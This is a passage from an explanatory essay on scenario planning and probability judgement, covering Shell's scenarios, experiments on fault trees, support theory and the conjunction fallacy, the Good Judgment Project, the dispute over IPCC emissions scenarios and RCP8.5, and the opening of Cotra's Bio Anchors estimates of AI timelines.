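Wilkinson and Kupers list three events that did not fit the energy model behind Shell's 2007 scenarios: the 2008 financial crisis, the American shale-gas boom and Germany's faster move to renewables after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Shell's planners had not predicted the financial crisis, but the company had used the model to study a deep recession. This earlier work let the planners show executives scenarios of a recession and recovery within days of the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers.

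### Evidence from other organisations

Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey by the consultancy Bain in which 65% of companies expected to use scenario planning in 2011. They also cite a survey of 77 large companies, which found that formal foresight work helped them notice and respond to change. But a survey cannot show what the same companies would have decided without that work. Wilkinson and Kupers conclude that Shell's scenarios about a particular project or country led to better decisions, while its global scenarios helped "only indirectly".

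Reviews of the research find little firm evidence that scenario planning works. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, say that most of the literature describes how to do it and asserts that it works, but rarely backs this up in a robust or standardised way. Oliver (2023), in *Scenario Planning*, reports only "tenuous" evidence that organisations successfully use the results in their strategy. Even the World Economic Forum (2023), which promotes corporate foresight, acknowledges that surprisingly few studies have tested its benefits.

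The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies evaluating scenarios, many of them relevant to public policy. It found that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if they contain irrelevant information, lack support from the people involved or have no settled place in the organisation. Companies have similar difficulties. In *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Phadnis (2025) says that many organisations still fail to use what they learn from scenarios in their strategic decisions. Wack had the same complaint about two-thirds of Shell's decision centres in 1972.

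The method may also not change managers' assumptions in the way Wack intended. Abdelwahed and colleagues call the evidence "mixed" on whether it counters tunnel vision and anchoring (sticking too closely to one's first assumption). A workshop can reproduce these biases, because the same experts choose the driving forces and write the stories. Kleiner reports a complaint from Napier Collyns, a veteran of Wack's team, that companies had reduced years of research and repeated revision to a three- or four-day workshop, after which people went back to business as usual.

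## Experiments on splitting a question and on telling a story

Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how the probabilities people give shift when they see a list of possible outcomes or read a story that ends in one of them. In most of the experiments, psychologists asked students about everyday matters such as cars and heart attacks, but some participants were mechanics, engineers or professional forecasters. Lists and stories both led people into inconsistent judgements, often because describing how an event could happen makes it seem more likely.

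### A list with branches missing

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, grouped into branches. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risks of systems such as nuclear reactors, which have had too few accidents to give a reliable accident rate. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a tree is incomplete, using the more familiar problem of a car that won't start (*Fault Trees*, 1978). *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details.

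They asked students to think of 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start, and to estimate how many of the delays were due to each branch of the tree. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups of students saw trees with three of the named branches missing. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

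| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | No starting system, ignition or mischief (29 students) | No battery, fuel or engine (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
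| "All other" if consistent with the full tree | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The second group should have moved the probability of the missing branches into the catch-all category, raising it to 7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1, or 46.8%. They gave that category an average of only 14.0%. They assigned most of the missing probability to the battery, the fuel system and the engine, which were still listed.

Slovic and his colleagues repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen mechanics who saw the full tree put "all other problems" at 6.0%. Sixteen who saw the tree without the starting system, ignition or mischief should have put it at 44.1%, but gave it 21.5%. Slovic and his colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing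 probability into "all other problems", compared with about 16% for students who saw the same tree. The groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened tree, though they still didn't adjust fully.

These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. Nobody counted real starting failures, so the students who saw the full tree may have been wrong too. The mechanics who saw it disagreed with them about several branches, giving the battery 41% where the students gave it 26%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that cars failed to start less often in total. A missing branch can therefore make the whole problem look smaller and the other branches look larger.

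Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, set out to test three explanations. Unlisted causes may not come to mind, which psychologists call low availability. It may be unclear which branch a cause belongs to, so that people put an ignition fault under "battery". Or people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. This trust is often reasonable, since a mechanic drawing a diagram for a customer is unlikely to leave out the ignition. It is a poor guide in forecasting, because whoever lists the outcomes doesn't know what the main ones will be.

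Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five of the reactor's emergency cooling systems because their control cables were too close together. If each system had a 1% chance of failing, someone who treated the failures as independent would multiply the five probabilities and put the chance of losing all five systems at one in ten billion. The fire is a missing branch, and it also makes the multiplication wrong, because if one system failed, the others would be much more likely to fail too.

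### Why the parts add up to more than the whole

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation for results like these. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind in its favour. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for its alternative B, then:

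judged probability of A = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking means replacing a broad description of an event with a list of specific ways it could happen, and it usually increases the description's support. For example, "the car won't start because of an electrical fault" has less support than "the car won't start because of the battery, the starter motor, the spark plugs or some other electrical fault", although both cover the same cases. Unpacking an event therefore makes it seem more likely, and unpacking the alternatives makes it seem less likely.

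The theory also explains subadditivity, the tendency for the judged probabilities of an event's parts to add up to more than the judged probability of the whole. Suppose a forecaster considers whether commercial fusion power will arrive before 2040, between 2040 and 2050, or after 2050 or never, and each outcome has a support of 3 when considered in detail. If the forecaster compares all three in equal detail, each gets a probability of 3 ÷ 9, or 0.33. If the forecaster instead judges each one separately against a vague "anything else", that alternative has a support of perhaps 4 instead of 6. Each outcome then gets 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43, and the three probabilities add up to 1.29.

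Dividing each probability by the total would bring each back to 0.33. That works here because all three probabilities have risen equally. If the forecaster had spent a week reading about fusion start-ups and a minute on the other two outcomes, the probability of early fusion would probably have risen the most, and rescaling would leave it too high.

Tversky and Koehler found that subadditivity was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. A forecaster might therefore get more consistent answers by asking how many of 100 similar projects would succeed, if similar projects exist. They also found that judged probabilities added up to 1 when there were only two possibilities. Idson, Krantz and colleagues challenge that part of the theory in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. In their experiments, the judged probabilities of two complementary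 outcomes sometimes added up to more than 1 and sometimes to less.

Subadditivity proves that some of the judgements are wrong, but not which ones. Someone who hears a list of electrical faults may realise that they had forgotten about the starter motor, and then the higher estimate is probably better. Or the list may just make the faults they had already thought of seem more important. *Fault Trees* reports an example of the second effect, in which people gave a branch more weight when the diagram showed it as two separate branches.

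### How the choice of outcomes changes the answer

Decision analysts usually avoid totals above 1 by asking people to divide 100% among a complete list of outcomes. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's answers then lean towards an equal split among the listed outcomes. Judged probabilities therefore change with how the outcomes are divided up, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen suggest this happens because people start by giving every outcome the same probability, which they call an "ignorance prior", and then adjust it too little for what they know.

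*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgements as a mixture of the support for an event and a prior belief that all the events are equally likely. For a list of n outcomes, a simple version would be:

judged probability = w × considered probability + (1 − w) × (1 ÷ n)

The weight w is 1 for someone who ignores the length of the list and 0 for someone who knows nothing about the subject and splits the probability equally. Suppose a forecaster's considered probability of commercial fusion by 2050 is 0.12, as in the example at the start, and w is 0.7.

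| Outcomes on the list | Calculation for commercial fusion by 2050 | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial fusion; no commercial fusion | 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 1/2 | 0.23 |
| Commercial fusion; three different ways of failing | 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 1/4 | 0.16 |
| Commercial fusion in one of three periods; no commercial fusion | 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 3/4 | 0.31 |

The forecaster knows the same things about fusion in every row, but the third list produces almost twice the probability of the second. Partition dependence is harder to spot than subadditivity because the probabilities on each list add up to 1. Anyone who asks experts to divide 100% among three or four scenarios for AI should expect some partition dependence.

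Letting people give a range doesn't solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which non-experts gave a lower and an upper probability, and both shifted with the list. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated Fox and Rottenstreich's 2003 experiments and supported the basic finding, but the effect depended on context more than expected. The weight w is therefore unlikely to be a constant that forecasters could measure once and correct for.

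Forecasters can partly correct for the bias toward an equal split by subtracting one answer from another. Suppose a forecaster answers two separate yes-or-no questions, whether commercial fusion will arrive by 2040 and whether it will arrive by 2050. If the considered probabilities are 0.04 and 0.12, the model gives answers of 0.178 and 0.234. Both include 0.15 from the equal split, which cancels when the forecaster subtracts the first from the second to get the probability for the 2040s. The result, 0.056, is still smaller than the considered 0.08, but the model shrinks all such differences by the same proportion, so the forecaster can at least compare one decade with the next.

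### When splitting improves an estimate

Forecasters can also use decomposition to estimate quantities. To estimate how many hairdressers work in France, for example, one could multiply the population by the number of haircuts each person has a year, then divide by the number of haircuts one hairdresser gives a year. If each of the three figures is typically wrong by a factor of 2 and the errors are unrelated, they will partly cancel, and the answer will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.3. If all three errors push the answer in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of 8. Splitting the question helps someone whose direct guess would be wrong by a factor of 20, but not someone whose guess would be within a factor of 2.

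MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found in experiments that decomposition made estimates of extreme and very uncertain quantities more accurate, but often made other estimates less accurate. Errors can also compound when a forecaster multiplies probabilities. If a forecaster gives each of five steps a probability of 0.8 when 0.9 would have been right, the result is 0.33 instead of 0.59.

Splitting can also change the question. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, summarises advice from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who recommends breaking hard questions into easier ones but warns against replacing one question with another. For example, one forecasting question was whether tests would find polonium in the body of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. A forecaster might be tempted to ask instead whether Israel would have been willing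 to assassinate him, which covers only one possibility because someone else could have poisoned him.

### Stories that seem more likely than their endings

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations.

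The second group's average was more than three times the first group's, even though every future with both an invasion and a break in relations is also a future with a break. Tversky and Kahneman call this error the conjunction fallacy. They also found it in a question about oil, which the same forecasters answered, and in one about floods, which 245 students in Canada answered.

| Outcome in 1983 | Cause added for the other group | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
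|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

(The averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.)

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred than to judge how likely both are. An invasion of Poland could well have led to a break in relations, and thinking about this raised the estimate. In a chain decomposition, a forecaster judges each step separately. They might give the invasion a probability of 2% and a break after an invasion 5%, then multiply these to get 0.1% for both. Adding perhaps 0.04% for all the other ways relations could collapse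 would give a total of 0.14% for a break.

Another of their experiments tested what makes an added cause persuasive. They gave 171 students a description of Mr. P., a secretive businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and asked them to rank several possible findings by probability. For half of the students, one finding was that he had killed an employee, and 23% of this group ranked it above his being a drug addict. The other half read that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", and 50% of them ranked this above drug addiction. According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive has this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to people anyway. They suspect that the effect was smaller for oil because a big drop in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

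A good scenario has all three properties. Pierre Wack wanted Shell's managers to consider causes they had overlooked, and the 1973 crisis showed that he was right to. The Istanbul results could mean that the story made the forecasters too confident, or that the forecasters without the story had forgotten about Poland. Unpacking raises the same question. Relations were not broken off in 1983, but this hardly helps us tell whether 0.14% or 0.47% was the better estimate.

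Critics of such experiments can object that people misunderstand the question. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice. People tended to rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". Perhaps they took the second statement to mean that she was a bank teller and not a feminist. The forecasters in Istanbul could not have misread the question this way, because each group saw only one version of it.

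Tversky and Kahneman also avoided the word "probability" by asking people to bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. When 59 people chose between the sequences RGRRR and RGRRRG, 63% preferred the second, although it can't come up unless the first does. The extra green makes the sequence look more typical of a mostly green die, just as adding an invasion makes a diplomatic break seem more plausible.

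Most people can follow the correct reasoning when someone shows it to them. Tversky and Kahneman gave another 88 students two arguments about a similar bet. The first was that the longer sequence can never win unless the shorter one does, and the second was that the longer sequence is closer to the expected mix of colours. This time 76% accepted the first argument. The same approach worked much less well on the Linda problem, perhaps because gambling encourages people to think about which outcomes will pay.

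Tversky and Kahneman write that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability. But they object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities, because a story tends to favour an outcome that requires several likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over one that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. A planner who writes a convincing account of a reactor being built on time will find it hard to write an equally convincing account of the project failing, because too many different things could go wrong.

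### Using several stories

If one story can make its ending seem too likely, a set of stories may do the same for several endings at once. In research for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock had political experts work through scenarios. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 1. This is roughly what support theory would predict, since imagining each outcome unpacks it.

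But making unlikely outcomes seem more likely can be useful if people have dismissed them too readily. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they claimed odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. When they claimed a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time, which would have justified odds of only 9 to 1. Another 40 people first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration. They did somewhat better, but when they claimed odds of at least 50 to 1, they were still wrong about one time in six.

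Experts can be just as overconfident. In a study by Hynes and Vanmarcke, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did.

Schoemaker (1993), a scenario researcher, argued that considering several scenarios can reduce this kind of overconfidence. Someone who has seriously imagined oil at both $2 and $13 a barrel is likely to give a wider range for its future price. The error that Tversky and Kahneman found would then partly offset the overconfidence. The two errors are unlikely to cancel exactly, and the benefit also depends on how different the stories are. Kahn and Wiener's worlds were rather similar, so reading all of them might have made someone more confident that the Soviet Union would survive.

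One story can also offset the effect of another. Kokotajlo reports that Tetlock sees some value in imagining how past events could have turned out differently, because it reminds people how uncertain things seemed at the time. One of the most accurate forecasters from Tetlock's later research told Kokotajlo that their online forums now often appoint a "red team" to argue against the majority view.

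### The Good Judgment Project

The most direct comparison of training in probabilities with training in scenarios comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in forecasting tournaments run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions. A typical question asked who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. The volunteers were better educated than average, and 83% were men.

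In the first year, the project randomly assigned forecasters to training in probabilities, training in scenarios or no training. Each course took about an hour or less. The probability course covered base rates (how often similar events have happened in the past), averaging several estimates, statistical models and common biases. In the scenario course, forecasters learned to make the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1, question their assumptions and identify the main causes. They then considered the best and worst cases, set a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time, and tried not to overcorrect for their biases.

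Both kinds of training worked about equally well. *Better forecasting*, a set of course notes on the research, puts the improvement in Brier scores at around 10% for each. Kokotajlo calculates that someone who was 80% confident of every answer, and right 80% of the time, would have placed roughly in the middle of the tournament. A 10% better score is equivalent to being 83% confident and right 83% of the time. The gain is modest, but large for an hour's work. Trained forecasters did better in all four years.

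Some of the gain may have come from motivation. Kokotajlo notes that the trained forecasters made more predictions per question, which suggests they were trying harder. But the training seems to have had a direct effect as well.

The scenario course started with the sum rule and ended with a numerical range, so it taught people to correct for subadditivity, the error that Tetlock's experts had made. A team following Wack's methods at Shell would have used neither the sum rule nor a numerical range. Much of the probability course was about base rates and averaging, which don't require anyone to split a question into parts. The experiment therefore didn't compare decomposition directly with storytelling, and its results don't show how well either method would have worked alone. They do suggest that people can think about scenarios and still forecast accurately when they also keep their probabilities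 consistent.

In later years the project merged the two courses into one, which told forecasters to imagine possible futures and use decision trees as well as check base rates. Forecasters could then tag their explanations with the principles they had used. Comparison with similar past events was the only principle with a significant positive link to accuracy. Since forecasters chose which principles to apply and report, this could partly reflect the kinds of questions on which they used them. But it fits Tetlock's advice to start with the base rate and then adjust for the details of the case.

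The tournaments also provide some evidence that numerical probabilities can convey information that vague phrases leave out. Mellers and colleagues recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had a "fair chance", which he apparently took to mean better odds. When the researchers rounded the best forecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10%, the forecasts became significantly less accurate, so a vague phrase would evidently have left out some of what those forecasters knew. Scenario planners who omit probabilities to avoid false precision may therefore be discarding information, at least on questions like those in the tournaments.

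These findings are much less certain to apply to the distant future. Most of the questions concerned events between a month and a year away, and IARPA chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%, which excluded remote possibilities like those the forecasters in Istanbul had considered. Kokotajlo writes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead but much less so at five, ten or twenty. He still recommends imitating the best forecasters, because people who were accurate on some subjects tended to be accurate on others, which suggests a general skill. But those forecasters practised on hundreds of questions and learned most of the answers within months, which nobody forecasting fusion power in 2050 can do.

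## Emissions scenarios and the dispute over giving them probabilities

Climate modellers need estimates of how much carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases people will emit up to 2100, which is much further ahead than any forecasting tournament covers. They use sets of scenarios designed for the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. These scenarios come without probabilities. Climate scientists have argued since 2001 about whether they should have them, and the argument intensified when many people began to treat one very high emissions scenario as the expected future.

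### Four storylines and forty paths

The IPCC published its best-known set of scenarios in the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000). The report bases them on four storylines, which differ in whether the world becomes more integrated or more regional, and in whether people put economic growth or the environment first.

| Storyline | Population | Economy | Energy technology |
|---|---|---|---|
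| A1 | Peaks mid-century, then falls | Very fast growth, poorer countries catch up | Rapid change, in fossil, non-fossil and balanced versions |
| A2 | Keeps rising | Slow, uneven growth | Slow change that varies by region |
| B1 | Peaks mid-century, then falls | Fast growth, mostly in services and information | Clean and efficient |
| B2 | Rises more slowly than in A2 | Moderate growth | Moderate change, with local solutions |

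Six teams then quantified the storylines, using computer models that link population, the economy, energy and land use to emissions. The models differ, so the same storyline led to several emissions paths. The teams produced forty paths in all, thirteen of which explored variations in energy technology.

Each of the forty paths is one of countless possible ones, so together they do not partition the future. The instructions for the Special Report on Emissions Scenarios ruled out any new climate policy, so no path assumed that countries would meet the targets of the Kyoto Protocol. The report also left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios from the edges of the literature, much as Kahn and Wiener had done. The IPCC called all forty paths "equally valid" and advised most users to work with more than one storyline. It was wary of probabilities because some uncertainty comes from things that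 nobody has thought to include, which it considered impossible to quantify even in principle.

### The argument in *Nature*

In May 2001, Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected to the missing probabilities. *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) argued that to combat global warming we must first assess how likely it is. In *Climate Change*, he also argues that policymakers can't decide how much to spend on avoiding a danger without knowing how probable experts think it is. The IPCC (2007) later summarised this side of the debate as the argument that if experts give no probabilities, policymakers will make up their own, without the techniques that experts can use to control known biases.

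Two of the researchers behind the scenarios, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, arguing that scientists should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. They said that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements or experiments, which are not possible for future social choices. Scientists can keep improving their estimates of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, because that is a physical quantity, but how much coal India burns in 2080 depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. IIASA, the Austrian institute where Nakicenovic directed a research programme, has since made a similar point, that uncertainty arising from today's choices can only be explored through "what-if" questions.

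Schneider was soon proved right about what users would do. By late July 2001, climate scientists who wanted a probability distribution for future warming had treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. Equal weighting still involves a choice, because the result depends on whether individual scenarios or groups of scenarios get equal weight. The scenarios originally fell into seven groups, four of them within A1, until a meeting in Kathmandu in March 2000 merged the coal-heavy and gas-heavy versions of A1. Weighting the groups equally would have given these fossil-fuel-heavy versions two-sevenths of the total weight before the merger and one-sixth after it.

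| What gets equal weight | Calculation | Probability of fossil-heavy A1 |
|---|---|---|
| The four storylines, then the three groups within A1 | 1/4 × 1/3 | 8% |
| The six final groups | 1/6 | 17% |
| The seven original groups | 2/7 | 29% |

The editorial decision in Kathmandu would thus have cut the probability of a fossil-heavy century from 29% to 17%, without any new evidence about coal or gas. This is another case of partition dependence, which can affect anyone who averages over a set of scenarios.

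Grubler and Nakicenovic's reply is weak in one respect, because judged probabilities don't require repeated trials, and volunteers in the Good Judgment Project forecast elections and other social choices with some success. But they forecast only about a year ahead. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting eighty years ahead, and Schneider's experts could easily have been as overconfident as the engineers who misjudged the embankment.

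The two sides also seem to have had different users in mind. A government deciding whether to phase out coal has little use for the probability that it will do so. It needs to know what would follow from each choice, which scenarios can describe. A coastal city can't control the world's emissions and has to plan around them. Suppose a sea wall costs $1 billion and would prevent $5 billion of damage, but only if emissions are high. Ignoring the timing of costs and benefits, the wall is worth building if the probability of high emissions is above 20%. Scenarios would show the city how the wall's benefits depend on emissions, but it would also need an estimate of that probability to decide whether to build.

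### Morgan and Keith's critique

Granger Morgan and David Keith argued in 2008 that the storylines themselves do harm. Past projections of energy use and emissions had been systematically overconfident, and Morgan and Keith thought detailed scenarios would make the overconfidence worse. The more detail a storyline contains, the more probable it seems to most people (the conjunction fallacy), and the harder it becomes to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. Scenarios meant to broaden people's thinking could therefore lead them to consider fewer possible futures.

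A single storyline can hide other routes to the same emissions. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) reports that modellers working on the newest emissions scenarios tried two very different stories for a high-emissions future, one about resurgent nationalism and regional conflict and the other about rapid economic growth, and got reasonably similar emissions. The ScenarioMIP team chose the nationalist story for its main high scenario. Someone who read only that story might worry less if countries started cooperating again, although faster growth could lead to much the same emissions.

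How much this matters in practice is less certain. Morgan and Keith relied on research into human judgement in general, and Schoemaker's work suggests that people who consider several contrasting scenarios may instead give wider ranges.

Morgan and Keith proposed making projections for particular decision makers instead of one set for everybody. For the city with the sea wall, an analyst could start with the outcome that matters, say a rise in sea level of more than half a metre by 2080, and look for every combination of emissions and ice loss that would produce it. Experts could then give probabilities to ranges of emissions that together cover all possibilities. The drawback is that each decision needs its own study.

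A model can also produce the ranges. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) describes an attempt to do this with a simple model of the economy and emissions. According to its introduction, researchers do not agree on the probability distribution of future emissions, and poorly calibrated projections lead to poor decisions about risk. These points support estimating the probabilities carefully, though Grubler and Nakicenovic could also cite them as reasons not to estimate them.

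### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000 confused readers, though the next set caused much more trouble. *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios* (Schenk and Lensink, 2007) traces the confusion, which had spread to *The Economist*, to weaknesses in how the IPCC presented the scenarios.

In 2007 the modellers decided that they didn't have time to start again with new storylines. *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), a defence of the scenarios on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, explains that they split the task. They first chose a few "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs, that spanned 99% of the scenarios already published, so that climate modellers could start work, and left the social and economic stories for later. The highest pathway, RCP8.5, was named after the 8.5 watts per square metre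 of extra energy that greenhouse gases would be trapping by 2100.

Covering 99% of published scenarios is quite different from covering 99% of the probability, since researchers publish scenarios for many reasons besides thinking them likely. RCP8.5 was near the top of the range by design, but it included no climate policy, and many researchers called it "business as usual". That phrase can mean what would happen if governments did nothing about the climate, or what will happen if the world carries on as it is. RCP8.5 was only one possibility for a world without climate policy, with higher emissions than most other no-policy scenarios. Using it to describe where the world was heading made it a forecast, which its designers had never offered.

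Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that scientists should stop presenting the worst case, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. They pointed out that it would require coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied the same year that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed very close to RCP8.5. But Matthew Burgess and colleagues looked at energy emissions alone and found that the paths in IPCC assessments had overshot actual emissions over the previous 15 years, according to *Eos*. Both findings can be true because total emissions include those from clearing forests. Neither is much evidence for or against the coal boom in RCP8.5, most of which was due decades later.

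Some defenders also stood by the label. Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in 2021 that calling RCP8.5 a business-as-usual pathway with no climate policies "remains 100% accurate" (quoted in Pielke, 2026, *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*). A better defence is that an improbable path can still be worth studying. Van Vuuren and colleagues want a high scenario in the new set so that researchers can study tipping points, extreme weather and the limits of adaptation. Those questions matter even if the scenario has a probability of a few per cent, as long as nobody treats the answers as a forecast.

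The argument resumed in April 2026, when Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, had "become implausible". They cited the falling cost of renewables, the introduction of climate policy and recent emissions trends. Pielke, a long-standing critic of the scenario, took this as an admission that tens of thousands of papers described "impossible futures". In May, President Trump declared "good riddance" to RCP8.5 in posts that *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) criticises for making false claims about the IPCC. RealClimate replied that every round of climate modelling gets new scenarios because the old ones diverge from actual events, and that scientists have long called the results projections, not predictions.

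Pielke goes too far with "impossible". Van Vuuren and colleagues call a scenario implausible when its likelihood is too low to be relevant to their purposes, which is a much weaker claim. But Pielke also disputes that cheap renewables and climate policy made such high emissions implausible. This disagreement is hard to resolve because RCP8.5 was published without a probability, so each side can assume one that suits its case. If it had given emissions that high a 5% chance, critics could hardly complain that it was oversold. If it had given them a 50% chance, it would now look like a bad forecast.

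### The scenarios of 2026

The new set has seven scenarios, designed for the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7), in which climate modelling groups around the world run the same simulations. The scenarios are named for their emissions, from High to Very Low, and some change course, such as High-to-Low. Van Vuuren and colleagues base the Medium scenario on policies in force in 2025, while High assumes that governments roll policies back. None of the seven is a no-policy baseline.

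Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, estimates that the seven scenarios lead to between 1.6°C and 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 1.5°C to 4.7°C for the previous set. The top of the range has fallen for the first time in four generations of scenarios. The new range is about half as wide, and Morgan and Keith would presumably ask whether knowledge of the next 75 years has improved that much. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that the future could fall outside the new range.

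They still give no probabilities. They require every scenario to be plausible, meaning its likelihood is "non-negligible", but they set no numerical threshold and call plausibility a subjective judgement. The judgement is also conditional, because the scenarios leave out any damage that warming does to economies or ecosystems. This omission matters most for High, where the damage would be greatest.

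The team means High to be "as high as plausible" and Very Low "as low as plausible", so they expect people to consider both less likely than the scenarios in between. They warn readers not to treat High as business as usual or Medium as the most likely outcome. Their reason for not assigning probabilities is more modest than the one Grubler and Nakicenovic gave in 2001. They accept that probabilistic projections of emissions can be valuable, but say these depend on choices and judgements that researchers don't widely share, and they leave the question of likelihood to later research. Dropping SSP5-8.5 was still a judgement about probability, because someone who dismisses only outcomes below 1% would set the upper limit higher than someone who dismisses anything below 10%.

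Once the emissions are fixed, climate scientists are quite willing to use probabilities. Hausfather gives the Medium scenario 2.9°C of warming by 2100 and a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150. WCRP's *cmip7 scenarios explainer*, from the World Climate Research Programme, which runs the project, says that under the new high-end scenario warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. To get an overall probability, a user has to divide future emissions into ranges that cover everything, then combine two sets of numbers:

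P(warming above 3°C) = sum over all ranges of P(emissions in the range) × P(warming above 3°C given that range)

In an invented example, the chance of passing 3°C by 2100 is 0.7 if emissions are high, 0.4 if they are medium and 0.05 if they are low. A planner who gives high, medium and low emissions probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 gets an overall chance of 0.39. Another planner, who expects faster cuts, uses 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5 and gets 0.24. They agree about how the climate responds to emissions, but their results differ because the scenario set has no probabilities and each planner has to guess them.

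## Biological anchors: weighting rival hypotheses about AI timelines

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, listed rival hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, gave each a weight, and combined them into a probability for every year. The IPCC had declined to do the same for emissions. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that could raise the world economy's growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. She posted the work as a *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". It became known as Bio Anchors because the hypotheses start from facts about brains and evolution.

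### The hypotheses

An AI model learns by trial and error in a process called training, and the cost depends mostly on the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. Cotra's hypotheses compare training a transformative model with something in biology.

| Hypothesis | Computation needed for training |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as a human brain performs while growing up |
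| Short horizon | Enough to train a brain-sized model on examples lasting seconds |
| Medium horizon | The same, with examples lasting hours or weeks |
| Long horizon | The same, with examples lasting years |
| Genome | Enough to train a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes |
| Evolution | As much as all animals' brains performed over evolutionary history |

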